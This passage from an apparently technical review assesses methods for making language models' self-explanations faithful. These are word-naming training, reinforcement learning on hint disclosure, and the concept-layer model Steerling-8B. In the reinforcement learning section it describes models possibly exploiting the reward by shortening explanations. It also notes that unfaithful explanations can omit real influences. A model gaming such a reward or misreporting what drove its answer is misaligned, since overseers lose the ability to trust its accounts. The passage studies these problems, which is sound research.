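| Blank it out | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
| Change it | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

The percentages for naming a word are low partly because many labels don't depend on a single word. In a sample of the Sentiment140 training data, removing the most influential word changed the label only 30.4% of the time, so the trained model's 25.5% is probably close to the best any one-word explanation could do. Training on correct labels instead of explanations either made little difference to faithfulness or reduced it.

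The improvement carried over better with some styles than others. A model trained to name the word in tweets also got better at naming it on SNLI, by 7.2 points, and on AG News, by 4.4. It also improved when it could name several words, and on tweets it got better at blanking words out and changing them. Models trained in those other two styles did poorly on new tasks.

Doi and colleagues ask whether the models had simply learned heuristics that suit the test. In the faithful explanations from a model trained on tweets, they found words like "not" and "hate" for tweets, but "Iraq" and "Google" for news topics. They take this as a sign that the model was not applying one fixed rule. However, "hate" and "Iraq" would influence most classifiers of tweets and news, so a model that had learned to name the most indicative word for each task would produce the same lists without any knowledge of itself.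 Swapping explanations between models, as Mayne and colleagues did, would help settle the question.

The score may also have improved because training changed the model's labels. Doi and colleagues say that accuracy did not drop significantly, but the accuracy of the larger model trained to name the word fell from 81.4% to 65.3% on SNLI and from 81.5% to 59.7% on AG News. If training made the labels less stable, removing a word would change them more often, and the score would rise even if the explanations were no better. This can't easily explain the result on Sentiment140, where accuracy rose from 71.2% to 78.8%.

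### Rewarding a model for mentioning what influenced it

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning to train free-text explanations. They adapted the tests that insert a word or hint into a prompt and check whether the explanation mentions it. One example is a question about why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Adding the word "secretly" might change a model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". If it does, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

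The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an insertion that changed the answer, or left out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Half of the training examples contained an insertion that had changed the answer. A model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would therefore earn the reward only half the time.

Cheah and colleagues evaluated the models by the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and whether the model mentioned it. When both are yes-or-no quantities, this equals the Matthews correlation that Feher and colleagues used. For example, if 50 of 100 insertions changed the answer, and a model mentions 40 of those and 10 of the other 50, the correlation is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50), or 0.6.

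They trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters on e-SNLI and on questions about social situations. The correlations were near zero before training. The table shows the correlations after training, on test questions from the same datasets.

| Insertion | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.536 | 0.404 |
| Someone's opinion, such as a teacher's | 0.664 | 0.607 |

The paper reports correlations of up to 0.691 on two datasets not used in training. These numbers call for some caution, because the figures for opinions, 0.664 and 0.607, are exactly the same as those given for a separate experiment, in which models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. Two different tasks are very unlikely to produce identical results, so one set may be a reporting error.

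The models in that other experiment learned to detect what influenced an answer, but they still left it out when they wrote explanations. Knowing what changed an answer and including it in an explanation seem to be partly separate skills, and only the reinforcement learning taught the second.

The training carried over poorly to different kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama had a correlation of 0.178 when the inserted text was someone's opinion. Training on opinions did not help with random words, and Qwen3 showed no transfer in either direction. A developer who wants a model to disclose an unexpected shortcut, like a director's name in a film review, would need much broader transfer.

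Cheah and colleagues looked for signs that the models were exploiting the reward. The models did not copy more of the prompt, but their explanations got shorter, especially those that mentioned no influence. A short explanation is less likely to mention an irrelevant word by accident, but it also gives the reader less information.

The way Cheah and colleagues calculated the reward and the scores has two further weaknesses. They checked for mentions by searching for forms of the inserted word, so "the teacher's opinion did not affect my answer" might count as a disclosure. They also determined only once, before training, which insertions changed the model's answer. Training may have changed the model's answers, and they acknowledge that the improvement may partly reflect this drift, but they did not measure it. They propose recalculating the influences throughout training as the next step,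 which would solve this problem.

Even with those fixes, the reward would cover only one inserted factor at a time, so an explanation could correctly mention the teacher's opinion, invent everything else, and still be rewarded.

### Models built so that explanations predict interventions

All of these methods start from a model whose internal workings nobody designed to be explained. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the explanation into the model instead. Their 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of labelled concepts just before its output. The score that it gives each possible next word y, which it then converts to a probability, is a sum:

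ℓ(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is whatever the labelled concepts don't account for. Suppose the word "terrible" gets a score of 4, of which 2.5 comes from a concept labelled "harsh criticism", 1 from "acting" and 0.5 from the remainder. Removing "harsh criticism" from this layer will lower the score to exactly 1.5. Nobody needs to run an experiment to find this out, because the explanation is part of the arithmetic that produces the output, as in a word-count classifier.

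Madsen and colleagues extracted descriptive tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a separate model to label over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts. Steerling-8B learned to predict the labels along with the text.

Steerling-8B was also meant to make deletion tests on the input meaningful. It learned by filling in masked words, so a text with a gap is an ordinary input for it. If deleting a word changes the output, the change is therefore less likely than in other models to be a reaction to a strange input.

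Madsen and colleagues require an explanation to predict the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance, which is zero for the concept layer. They also require the intervention to be of a kind the model was trained on. This standard is stricter than agreement with human highlights or with an observer's guesses.

Adding concepts to a model seems to reduce its performance moderately. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments with smaller models, the reduction did not grow as the models got larger, and their concepts became easier to interpret.

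A model of this kind can still mislead readers, because the arithmetic guarantees that the numbers are correct but not that the labels are. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The explanation would correctly predict the effect of removing the concept, but a reader would not learn that gender had affected the output. The remainder ρ(y) can also include unlabelled influences, although the model does output its size.

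The sum also covers only the last step of the computation. An ordinary transformer computes how active each concept is, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand that part. If the name Spielberg activated a concept labelled "praise", the explanation would attribute a favourable output to praise. To find the name's role, someone would have to mask words in the input, but masking them one at a time can miss a cause when two words provide the same evidence.
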